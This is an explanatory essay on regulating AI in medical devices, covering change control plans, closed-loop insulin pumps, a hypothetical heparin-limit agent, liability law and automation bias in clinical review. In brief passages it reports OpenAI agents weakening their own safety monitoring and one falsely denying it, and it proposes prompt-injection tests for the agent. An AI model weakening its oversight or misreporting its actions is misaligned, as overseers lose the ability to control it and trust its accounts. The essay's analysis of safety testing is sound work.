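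Without notice, the company has to detect the update from the tool's output, which is difficult because generative AI can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the company regularly runs 500 test cases and the tool makes an unsafe recommendation in 1% of them. If an update doubles the rate to 2%, the average rises from five unsafe recommendations per run to ten. If the company investigates whenever a run produces ten or more, a single run will catch the change only about 54% of the time, and about 3% of runs on the unchanged model will trigger a needless investigation. Three independent runs would catch the change about 90% of the time, but pharmacists may have acted on the tool's recommendations by then.

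Lenz points out that US quality rules require a new check when the design changes, but generative AI may change continuously or drift in performance without a distinct modification.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file", in which a foundation model's developer could give the agency confidential information that device makers could cite in their submissions. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. A file could help the FDA understand the original model, but the pump company would still need to find out about Monday night's update.

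The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorisation in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to do this, although earlier guidance allowed it. That caution seems right for decisions that cannot be reversed, but accepting more uncertainty is easier to justify when a pharmacist checks the tool's recommendations.

### Does anyone examine the particular change?

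The main argument for PCCPs is that they move human judgement earlier without removing it. The company and the FDA choose the pass marks before they know the results, so the company can't lower the standard if the model disappoints. The company must also produce and keep the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, and it must still review and approve design changes as usual. However, an outside reviewer no longer checks each change.

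How much that matters depends on what an outside reviewer would have found. In many of the recalls, software or settings that were sound in themselves failed when combined with particular equipment. An FDA reviewer reading a submission about Tandem's phone app would probably have missed the battery drain too. Such faults are a stronger reason to demand realistic testing and close monitoring, which a good plan can require, than to demand a second review of the paperwork.

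The objection is stronger when circumstances change after the FDA has authorised the plan. The guidance sets no expiry date for these plans. A pass mark chosen in 2026 may no longer be suitable in 2031 if the hospital treats different patients or doctors prescribe differently. Someone reviewing the change itself in 2031 might notice this. The FDA asks companies how they will keep their data current, but they have to answer that in advance too.

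Frequent updates add to the risk. Suppose one update in 100 has a harmful fault that the planned tests miss. A company that updates once a year has about a 3% chance of releasing at least one such fault in three years, while a company that updates monthly has about a 30% chance. Monthly updates may still be worthwhile if they improve the device enough, but they make a working rollback much more important.

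With manual implementation, someone at the manufacturer can look at the results and stop a release that passed its tests but seems wrong. Automatic implementation can remove that person too. With the tool that recommends heparin limits, a pharmacist would still see the recommended limit before it reached a pump. In a closed-loop insulin pump whose dosing model updated itself, the tests and limits in the plan could be the last check before the patient received the dose.

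## When may a device or an AI agent act without asking first?

Closed-loop insulin pumps are the clearest example of a live device that may act without a person approving each change. They adjust treatment hundreds of times a day. Regulators allow this because the manufacturer has shown that the device stays within tested bounds and does something reasonably safe when it can no longer track the patient's condition. An AI agent that released drug limits to a fleet of hospital pumps would meet few of those conditions.

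### How an insulin pump doses by itself

The t:slim X2, the pump whose phone app drained its battery in 2024, runs dosing software called Control-IQ, which the FDA authorised in December 2019. The software takes readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. Doctors usually want glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the loop works roughly like this:

1. The sensor measures glucose every five minutes.
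2. The software predicts the level 30 minutes ahead.
3. If the prediction is above 160, the software increases background insulin. Below 112.5 it cuts back, and below 70 it stops the insulin. Above 180 it can also give a correction dose.
4. The software keeps each dose within bounds. It gives at most one automatic correction an hour, and only 60% of what the usual formula recommends.
5. If sensor readings stop for about 20 minutes, the pump falls back to the background rate in the patient's own settings.

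The wearer still has to tell the pump about meals.

The bounds matter most when the sensor is wrong. Suppose the software predicts a glucose level of 220, and one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose by 50. To reach 110, the usual formula gives a dose of 2.2 units, and Control-IQ delivers about 1.3. If the patient's glucose was really steady at 120, the smaller dose would eventually lower it to about 54, which is dangerously low, and the full dose would lower it to about 10, which could be fatal. In practice, the next reading arrives five minutes later, so the software has a chance to stop the background insulin before the correction takes full effect.

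The software receives a reading every five minutes and makes 288 decisions a day. A person who had to approve each one would get no sleep, and much of the benefit comes overnight.

Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) tested Control-IQ in a six-month randomised trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% of the day for the 112 people using Control-IQ, and stayed at 59% for the other 56, who had a pump and a sensor without automatic dosing. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The Control-IQ group also spent about 13 minutes a day less below 70 mg/dL, so the improvement didn't come from simply giving more insulin. Nobody in either group had a severe low, but one person using Control-IQ developed diabetic ketoacidosis.

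The iLet leaves less for the user to set, and its results are more mixed. In a 13-week trial of 326 people, the Bionic Pancreas Research Group (2022) found that it lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, by half a percentage point compared with usual care. Severe low blood sugar occurred at a rate of 17.7 events per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 without it. Those rates come from roughly ten events in the iLet group and three in the usual-care group, which was half the size, so chance could easily explain the difference. But the trial was too short to rule out a real increase.

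### The rules for closed-loop devices

Control-IQ was the first device in the United States of a new type called the interoperable automated glycemic controller. The FDA put the type in Class II and set special controls that every device of the type must meet. Under 21 CFR 862.1356, the manufacturer must provide clinical data from the device's intended users. It must also show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and that the device keeps a record of its commands, alarms and malfunctions.

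The regulation also normally limits the controller to glucose sensors that meet a separate accuracy rule and pumps that the FDA has cleared for outside control. The manufacturer must specify what each connected device has to do, and must agree with the other companies on who handles complaints. These requirements seem sensible, given how many of the recalls came from mismatched parts.

Under the accuracy rule, more than 99% of sensor readings above 180 must be within 40% of the true blood value. A reading of 220 when the true value is 120 is well outside that range. If one reading in 100 were that far off, a patient whose glucose stayed high would get nearly three such readings a day. The bounds on each dose and the next measurement have to handle these errors.

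The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives broader, non-binding advice on closed-loop devices. It recommends that manufacturers plan for patients who respond unusually, sensors that fail, and users who stop paying attention because the device normally works without their help. It also recommends a defined fallback mode that the device enters when it can no longer control treatment reliably.

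A fallback only works if the device still has power, which the Tandem pumps with drained batteries did not.

### Brain stimulation and sedation

Deep brain stimulation eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain. Older systems deliver constant stimulation until a clinician changes it. In February 2025 the FDA approved an adaptive version from Medtronic, which reads a brain signal linked to symptoms and raises or lowers the stimulation in response, within upper and lower limits set by the clinician. The clinician can also switch the patient back to constant stimulation. Medtronic's main trial enrolled patients who were already stable on constant stimulation, so each had a fallback known to work.

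Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine that the FDA approved in 2013, is closer to the heparin example because it controlled a hospital drug. It gave propofol to patients having procedures such as colonoscopies. If the patient's oxygen level or breathing dropped, the machine could reduce or stop the drug by itself, but only the clinical team could decide to deepen sedation. It made sense to let the machine act alone only to reduce sedation, because too much can stop a patient breathing, while too little is unpleasant. The company withdrew Sedasys in 2016 after poor sales.

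### What the heparin agent lacks

The table compares the insulin pump with an AI agent that could raise the hospital group's heparin limit from 25 to 30 by itself.

| | Closed-loop insulin pump | Agent releasing heparin limits |
|---|---|---|
| Patients exposed to one decision | One | About 100 on heparin at any time |
| Bounds | At most one partial correction an hour | Any limit up to the pump software's maximum of 40 |
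| Measurement | Glucose, every five minutes | Alert logs, which go quieter when the limit rises |
| Fallback | The patient's own background rate | The old limit, which takes days to reach every pump |

The hospital could fairly easily cap each increase and start with a few pumps. Measuring whether a higher limit is safe is much harder. Clinicians typically check heparin's effect with a blood test about six hours after changing the dose, to see whether the dose suits that patient. An agent could see thousands of normal results and still have no evidence that the fleet's higher hard limit was safe, because the limit matters only when someone makes an entry error.

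So an insulin pump's good record is a poor argument for giving an AI agent the same freedom. It does show that requiring human approval for every change would be a mistake, since people in the Control-IQ trial were better off when the software adjusted their insulin without waiting for their approval.

### The FDA's two axes

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices proposes placing each device function on a grid. The activity axis is how independently the function acts, and the consequence axis is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone who relied on it. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, gives the FDA's examples.

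The four levels of activity range from providing information without directing anyone, such as a heart disease risk score, to acting without supervision. Urging a patient to seek emergency care is at the second level.

The consequence axis runs from limited to severe. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust background insulin, ranks high even though the software only gives information. Among software that acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because a wrong stroke treatment can cause a fatal bleed.

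The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction wouldn't make it less directive. Because a conversation can start with general information and end with an instruction, the agency would also look at how realistic conversations develop. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to spot a bad answer. The agency would count errors in both directions, since a tool that sends everyone to hospital also does harm.

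None of this is guidance, and the FDA states that the paper proposes no policy change and sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance took years to follow. In the meantime, policy emerged from individual decisions. Change control plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress gave them a legal basis. Formal policy on generative AI could take just as long.

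Covington lists three practical questions that the grid also leaves open: whether a given function is a medical device, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, and how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. Until these are answered, a company could place its product correctly on the grid and still not know which tests to run.

Lenz compares the two axes with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which considers the probability and severity of harm. In this comparison, the activity axis stands in for probability, because errors are more likely to reach the patient as oversight decreases. That is often true, but Control-IQ is a counterexample. The paper doesn't cover it because it isn't generative AI, but it would rank high on both axes. Yet in the trial, people using it spent less time with low glucose than people who managed their own doses. A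 high position on the grid is therefore better treated as a reason to require more evidence than as a finding that the device is unsafe. That seems to be what the FDA intends, since it would expect more evidence for devices placed higher.

### Placing the heparin agent

An agent that recommends a limit of 30 is directing an action, and a wrong limit can lead to a brain bleed. It would rank high on consequences for the same reason as advice on background insulin, even if its output were called a "suggestion". Its users are pharmacists, who can check the reasoning better than a patient could, and that should count somewhat in its favour.

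The agent could also move from providing information to taking action within a single session. A pharmacist asks it to summarise last month's alerts. The agent then points out that heparin causes most of them, recommends a new limit, and offers to publish the file. If the pharmacist types "yes, go ahead", the shift has taken four exchanges. Whether publishing the file counts as supervised depends on what the pharmacist read before approving it.

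Neither axis of the grid explicitly includes the number of patients affected. An agent that changes a whole fleet of devices could therefore fall in the same square as one that changes a single patient's dose, even though the fleet change could do far more damage. The grid also leaves out whether anyone can reverse the action.

The FDA's ideas for testing include reversibility. The agency is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, in which a device first goes through non-clinical tests on up to ten elements. Most concern medical knowledge, safe behaviour and consistency. One covers agents, and Innolitics summarises it as planning within safe bounds, recognising errors from tools, and stopping for human checkpoints before irreversible actions. Arnold & Porter add that the FDA asks whether agents need extra evaluation because they act in several steps, use outside tools and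 leave fewer opportunities for human review.

Each of these would be a useful test for the heparin agent:

- The library server reports that 1,500 pumps have received the new file, but some haven't installed it. Does the agent treat the release as complete?
- A comment in a staff request tells the agent to ignore its usual limits. Does it obey? The FDA lists this kind of attack, called prompt injection, under a separate safety element.
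- The request gives a heparin rate in units per hour, and the library uses units per kilogram per hour. Does the agent convert it correctly, or notice that the number is implausible?

The checkpoint is the hardest to test because the agent has to recognise that publishing a library, unlike editing a draft, may be irreversible. An agent that treated publishing as routine file handling would skip the checkpoint, much as OpenAI's agents took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring. The hospital can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by giving it only logins that cannot publish.

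After these tests, the device would go through clinical confirmation. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs during real care and staff record its output without acting on it. An agent could spend several months proposing heparin limits that nobody releases, while pharmacists compare its proposals with their own decisions. This would show how often the agent and the pharmacists disagree, but not who was right or what nurses would do once the limit had changed.

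### Keeping the language model away from the dose

When a drug is dangerous, one option is to let a language model handle the conversation but not decide the dose. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared software of this kind from UpDoc on 23 December 2025 (K253281). The language model conducts the conversation, a fixed protocol determines the dose, and a clinician supervises. Innolitics says the FDA did not clear "an autonomous LLM physician".

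Press accounts disagree on whether any such device exists. After the discussion paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics is more specific, giving a date and a number that anyone can look up in the FDA's public database, but its account is a consultancy's, not the agency's own record. Both could be right if UpDoc had clearance but wasn't yet on sale. They may also differ on what counts as regulated use of generative AI, because the part of the product that decides the dose isn't generative.

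A hypothetical protocol for background insulin illustrates this separation. The protocol adds two units if a patient's morning glucose has averaged above 130, subtracts four if it has averaged below 80, and otherwise leaves the dose unchanged. The language model collects the readings and passes them to the protocol, which calculates the dose. The model then explains the result to the patient.

The protocol always gives the same answer for the same numbers, so the company can test it completely. Whole-number glucose averages from 40 to 400 and current doses from 1 to 100 units make 36,100 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. The company can't test the model this way, because nobody can list every conversation a patient might have with it.

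The model can still cause harm by passing on the wrong number. Suppose a patient on 20 units has an average of 75, and the model records 175. The protocol adds two units instead of subtracting four, so the patient takes 22 units instead of 16, more than a third too much. The protocol still limits the error, since a model choosing its own dose could have made a far larger one. The software should probably show the patient the recorded readings, and display the dose directly from the protocol so that the model can't misstate it.

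An earlier trial suggests why the approach is attractive. Nayak and colleagues (2023), writing in *JAMA Network Open*, gave 16 adults with type 2 diabetes a voice assistant that guided them through insulin adjustments, and compared them with 16 who had usual care. The median time to reach the right dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days, the length of the trial, with usual care. The results are evidence that frequent contact and a steady protocol help, but the trial was very small, and it doesn't show that language models are safe because the assistant wasn't a modern language model.

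The hospital group could copy the design. The language model would read the alert logs and draft the proposal, and a fixed rule would reject any limit more than 10% above the last one the committee approved. With an approved limit of 25, the rule would allow at most 27.5 and block the agent's proposal of 30. Because the rule compares each proposal with the committee's figure and not with the agent's own last change, it would also stop small increases from adding up to more than 10%. Clinicians have long experience with rules for adjusting insulin, but there seems to be no comparable tested rule for when a hospital should raise a hard limit, so the 10% would be a guess.

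### What the comments asked for

Patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments on the discussion paper, Reuter reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* puts the total above 500.

Business groups broadly like the grid but worry about how the FDA will use it. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports both axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise describe similar products differently. The Chamber doesn't want the grid to become a "de facto new classification system", or to have sharp boundaries where a small difference in wording leads to a much heavier burden. It fears companies would then design products with the boundaries in mind instead of the risk.

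The Chamber also opposes treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. This is a fair point, but it doesn't really answer the FDA's concern. When no professional reviews the output before the patient acts on it, the patient's difficulty in spotting an error adds to the risk. The Chamber itself wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output, which leads to a similar conclusion.

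Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they think the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA, which represents US doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Few people would object to that aim, but there is disagreement about who should do the work.

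In an earlier FDA consultation on how AI devices perform in real use, patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, according to MedTech Dive. Medical groups said that manufacturers should do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. Opinions split similarly after the FDA's advisory committee met on generative AI in November 2024. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that the device industry group AdvaMed considered the agency's powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its pathways.

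These positions conflict on the FDA's question about accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours the exchange, arguing that studies before sale test one version of a model at one moment and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics would profit from faster clearances, but its first argument is sound. But industry groups in the earlier consultation opposed universal monitoring requirements. If companies do less testing before sale and monitoring remains largely voluntary, patients take on the extra uncertainty and get little in return.

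The exchange looks particularly poor for the heparin agent, because raising the limit too far leaves fewer alerts to monitor. The provider groups' answer doesn't fit well either. If the hospital itself connected a general-purpose agent to its drug library, no device maker tested the agent for that job, and the hospital is best placed to evaluate it.

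## Who is accountable, and does human approval help?

If an AI agent proposes a heparin limit that injures a patient, a person or an organisation has to answer for it, because neither US nor EU law holds software responsible. A hospital could have a pharmacist sign off every change, which would identify someone to hold responsible but wouldn't show that the pharmacist had a real chance of spotting a mistake.

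### Company managers in the United States

A manufacturer answers to the FDA for the design of its device and for any changes it makes to that design. Since February 2026 the agency's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality management systems. Under the standard, top management must fund and staff the system, review it at planned intervals, and appoint a member of management to oversee it. Managers can delegate testing of a new alarm algorithm, but they remain responsible for having a system that ensures it is tested.

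Senior managers can also face criminal charges personally. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975), which concerned rodents in a food warehouse. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the FDA wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore in late 1971 and still saw signs of rodents there the following March. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

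The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. They didn't have to prove that he knew of the violation or took part in it. An officer who was "powerless" to prevent a violation has a defence. Three justices dissented because they thought the jury instructions were circular. The judge had told jurors to convict if they found Park responsible, without explaining what "responsible" meant.

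The same statute covers medical devices, so an executive at a pump company could be prosecuted if the company sold significantly changed software without the 510(k) clearance it needed. Leaving the decision to an AI agent would probably be no better a defence than leaving it to dependable subordinates. The 1970 letter counted against Park because it had given him notice that his system of delegation wasn't working. An executive who had read reports of an agent exceeding its instructions would be in much the same position.

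The doctrine applies less readily to hospitals. Raising the heparin limit from 25 to 30 stays within the approved range and doesn't violate the device statute, so an injured patient would normally sue the hospital for negligence. James Hennessy, a lawyer interviewed in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), thinks there isn't yet enough case law to predict how courts will divide liability when a clinician follows an AI agent's advice. He adds that physicians remain accountable to state licensing boards, and pharmacists hold licences too.

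The hospital may not recover much from the agent's supplier. Stacey B. Lee, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, warns hospital equipment teams that vendors often cap their liability at the price of the software licence. That cap may be a few thousand dollars, while losses from a harmful recommendation can reach six figures.

### Companies and hospitals in the European Union

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires each manufacturer to have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance". This person needs either a relevant degree and a year's experience with device regulation or quality systems, or four years of such experience. The job includes ensuring that the company checks devices before releasing them, keeps the technical documents current and reports serious incidents. The company may not penalise the person for doing the job properly, which gives some protection to someone who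 refuses to release a device.

The AI Act divides human oversight of high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider's duty, reproduced online in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is to design the system so that overseers can interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also allow them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under the deployer's duty, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For AI in medical devices, both duties start in August 2028.

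*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring a person who can override the system, not just a person somewhere in the process. It cites draft Commission guidelines under which a system stays in the high-risk class if the person reviewing its output can't overturn that output in practice.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on providers when design and working context also cause automation bias. The criticism seems right for drug libraries. A software company can warn pharmacists not to trust the agent too much, but only the hospital decides how much time they have to check its work.

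Patients have a separate route to compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a company sold an insulin pump in 2027 and released an app update in 2028 that drained the pump's battery, it couldn't defend itself by showing that the pump had worked when it was sold.

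The new directive would help a patient less with the heparin limit, because the hospital's pharmacist entered that value and it wasn't an update from the pump company. The patient would probably have to sue the hospital under national negligence law. The directive treats software developers as manufacturers, so the patient might also have a claim against the agent's developer, but would have to show that the agent itself was defective. The directive doesn't bind the United Kingdom, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the EU's 1985 directive.

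### When a hospital takes on a manufacturer's duties

Under US rules, a hospital can become a remanufacturer if it significantly changes a device's specifications or intended use, rather than just choosing a setting. The FDA's 2024 guidance on remanufacturing lists installing the original maker's updates and returning software to an earlier configuration as activities that are probably not remanufacturing. A hospital can therefore usually roll back a change without becoming a remanufacturer.

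The MDR has an equivalent rule, with a partial exemption for devices that hospitals make or modify for their own patients. One condition is that no suitable equivalent is on the market. Under the Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also count as its manufacturer.

The AI Act has a similar rule for the agent. If a hospital gives a general-purpose AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, the hospital becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must then share the information the hospital needs, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, introduced fines for developers that don't cooperate.

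These rules fit deliberate alterations best, but an AI agent with access to the pump's software could make one that nobody at the hospital intended. The hospital could then suddenly have a manufacturer's duties without the staff or documents to meet them.

### Why an AI agent cannot hold these duties

The laws assign the duties to people and organisations. The US device statute defines a "person" as an individual, partnership, corporation or association. The AI Act gives oversight to "natural persons", meaning human beings. No AI agent has the professional experience that the MDR requires of a compliance officer.

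A legislature could change those definitions. The law has long treated companies as persons. But a company has money to pay damages and directors whom a court can punish, whereas an agent has no money of its own and no licence to lose, and its developer can replace it the next day. Making an agent legally responsible would mostly protect the people who chose to use it. An agent's account of its own conduct may also be unreliable, as when one of OpenAI's agents falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring.

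### A person to blame and a person who catches mistakes

Someone who argues that "a human must approve every change" may mean that a named person should answer for each change, or that the person's review will stop bad changes. The first is a rule about responsibility. It can be right even if the reviewer never catches a bad change, because patients and regulators need someone who must explain the decision and put things right. The second is a claim about how well people review AI output, which researchers can test.

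*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that overseers can fail to detect a wrong output or fail to intervene effectively. Most experiments measure only detection, and most involve doctors making diagnoses. There seems to be no published trial of pharmacists reviewing drug limits that an AI agent proposed.

### How often reviewers accept wrong advice

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians each assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received error-free suggestions, while some of the other group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The second group scored about 14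 percentage points lower, even though the physicians were free to ignore the AI. The trial had no group without AI, so some of that gap reflects how much good advice helped the first group.

A crossover trial in lung pathology, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), found much less harm. Pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. In 12 of those cases, a pathologist who had been right adopted the AI's wrong answer. These were 10% of the AI's errors but only 0.2% of all assessments, because this AI was rarely wrong.

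*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also in pathology, reported an automation bias rate of about 7%. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted 49 (23.9%) of an agentic AI's wrong outputs. Results were far worse in an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI that was always right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

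Some figures in this literature are less alarming than they sound. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance. That is the share of those errors due to automation bias, not how often clinicians made them. If AI reduced a clinic's errors from 100 to 22, and automation bias caused ten of the 22, the share would be 45.5% even though patients would be much better off.

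The spread of results matters more to the hospital group than any single result. If the agent makes 100 proposals and five are wrong, pharmacists who accept one wrong proposal in ten would release 0.5 bad changes on average. Pharmacists who accept eight in ten would release four, and the record would show the same signatures in both cases.

A better agent would make fewer mistakes, but it would also give its reviewers less practice at finding them. If one proposal in 200 is wrong and a pharmacist reviews four a month, the pharmacist will see a wrong one about once every four years. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 textbook chapter from a society for regulatory professionals, compares this to a partly self-driving car. The driver might travel 100,000 km before having to prevent an accident, and by then may have stopped paying attention.

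### Do explanations help?

Explanations from an AI seem to help people accept its right answers more than they help people catch its wrong ones. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gained little, and when the top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, they followed it 80% of the time.

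Step-by-step reasoning didn't make radiologists noticeably more sceptical. Those who saw it followed such errors 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who saw a bare answer with little or no explanation. The ranked list made radiologists more likely to follow the errors than either of these formats.

Similarly, in the study of agentic AI, physicians wrongly distrusted 52.9% of correct outputs from a version that couldn't use tools, but only 4.6% from the agent, whose tool use they could follow. Their trust in wrong outputs hardly differed, at 27.4% for the version without tools and 23.9% for the agent. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased AI advice. A pharmacist who reads the agent's fluent case for a limit of 30 has therefore not yet checked that limit, because the agent making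 the case may be wrong.

### What nurses do with pump alerts

Pump alerts test human judgement in the reverse situation, where the pump warns a person about what they have entered. Souza and colleagues found that users overrode 96.4% of the 3.8 million warnings that their pumps allowed them to override. This doesn't prove carelessness, because the data couldn't show whether the overrides were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies of warnings shown to prescribers, and for dose alerts the studies' assessors judged between 44% and 89% of overrides appropriate.

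The alerts do show that people get into the habit of confirming when they are asked to confirm the same kind of thing repeatedly, nearly always for no good reason. An agent that sends a pharmacist 30 small proposals a week, almost all of them fine, could produce the same habit. Grouping related proposals might help, as long as it doesn't cause the pharmacist to miss a dangerous one.

Hard limits don't depend on anyone heeding a warning. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, they blocked 160 attempts to exceed the maximum dose, some by 7 to 29 times, while staff overrode 79% of the warnings at the soft maximum. Hard limits produced 68% of the "good catches" in Souza and colleagues' data, but the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, whether or not the entry was a mistake. Still, a block is more dependable than a prompt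 for gross errors. The same reasoning supports a fixed cap on the agent's proposals, which would work even when the approver is tired.

### The moral crumple zone

Some critics think nominal approval is worse than useless. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how human operators instead protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Its cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes more than the design of the systems.

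The heparin example could easily go the same way. Hospital managers buy the agent and cut pharmacy staffing because the agent saves work. A pharmacist with 15 proposals to clear before the end of a shift reads the agent's summary and approves the new limit. When a patient bleeds, investigators find the pharmacist's name beside the change, and the managers can point out that a qualified professional approved it.

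*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight". A recorded review may provide little evidence of whether the organisation could have detected or stopped the error, and it can hide weak oversight from the organisation itself. If managers believe that a pharmacist is catching mistakes, they have less reason to cap the agent's proposals or run a longer trial.

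*Park* assigns blame in almost the opposite way. The Court held the company president responsible because he had the power to prevent the violation. By that standard, a pharmacist who couldn't realistically refuse would be the wrong person to punish, and the manager who set the workload would be a better candidate. But *Park* governs only criminal charges under one statute, so a hospital could still discipline the pharmacist, and a patient's lawyer could still name the pharmacist in a lawsuit.

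### When approval does work

The reply to Elish's criticism is that it applies only to bad approval. A reviewer with enough time, independent evidence and the power to refuse can catch errors, and some experimental evidence supports each part of this claim.

The best evidence is for giving reviewers independent information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the two aids separately, so it's unclear which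 one helped, and the rating would fail if all the models made the same mistake. For heparin, the raw alert log and the patients' records would be better independent evidence, because they don't depend on any model's opinion.

Independence matters just as much if the hospital adds a second approver. If each misses 30% of errors, independently of the other, about 9% will get past both. If both read only the agent's summary, they may well miss the same errors, in which case the second approval adds almost no protection.

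The evidence that time matters is weaker. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but pathologists under pressure did follow wrong AI output more closely. The researchers note that they had few cases of bias, so the study could have missed an effect on frequency. Arithmetic is more persuasive. A pharmacist who spent ten seconds on each of a library's 40,000 sets of rules would need 111 hours, and could check less than 1% of the library in one hour. Approving a whole library is only meaningful if software separate from the agent reliably shows what changed.

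Accountability can improve review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability as well as with the task and interface. In a laboratory experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer automation errors if they were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other things, such as speed, didn't have the same benefit. A hospital that judges pharmacists by how quickly they clear the agent's queue is therefore unlikely to reduce these errors.

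The power to refuse is the hardest of the three to test in a laboratory, because participants don't risk annoying their manager by refusing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* says reviewers need organisational protection, among other things. The MDR gives similar protection to a manufacturer's compliance officer, but not to the hospital pharmacist who approves a drug library.

### Reviewing decisions afterwards

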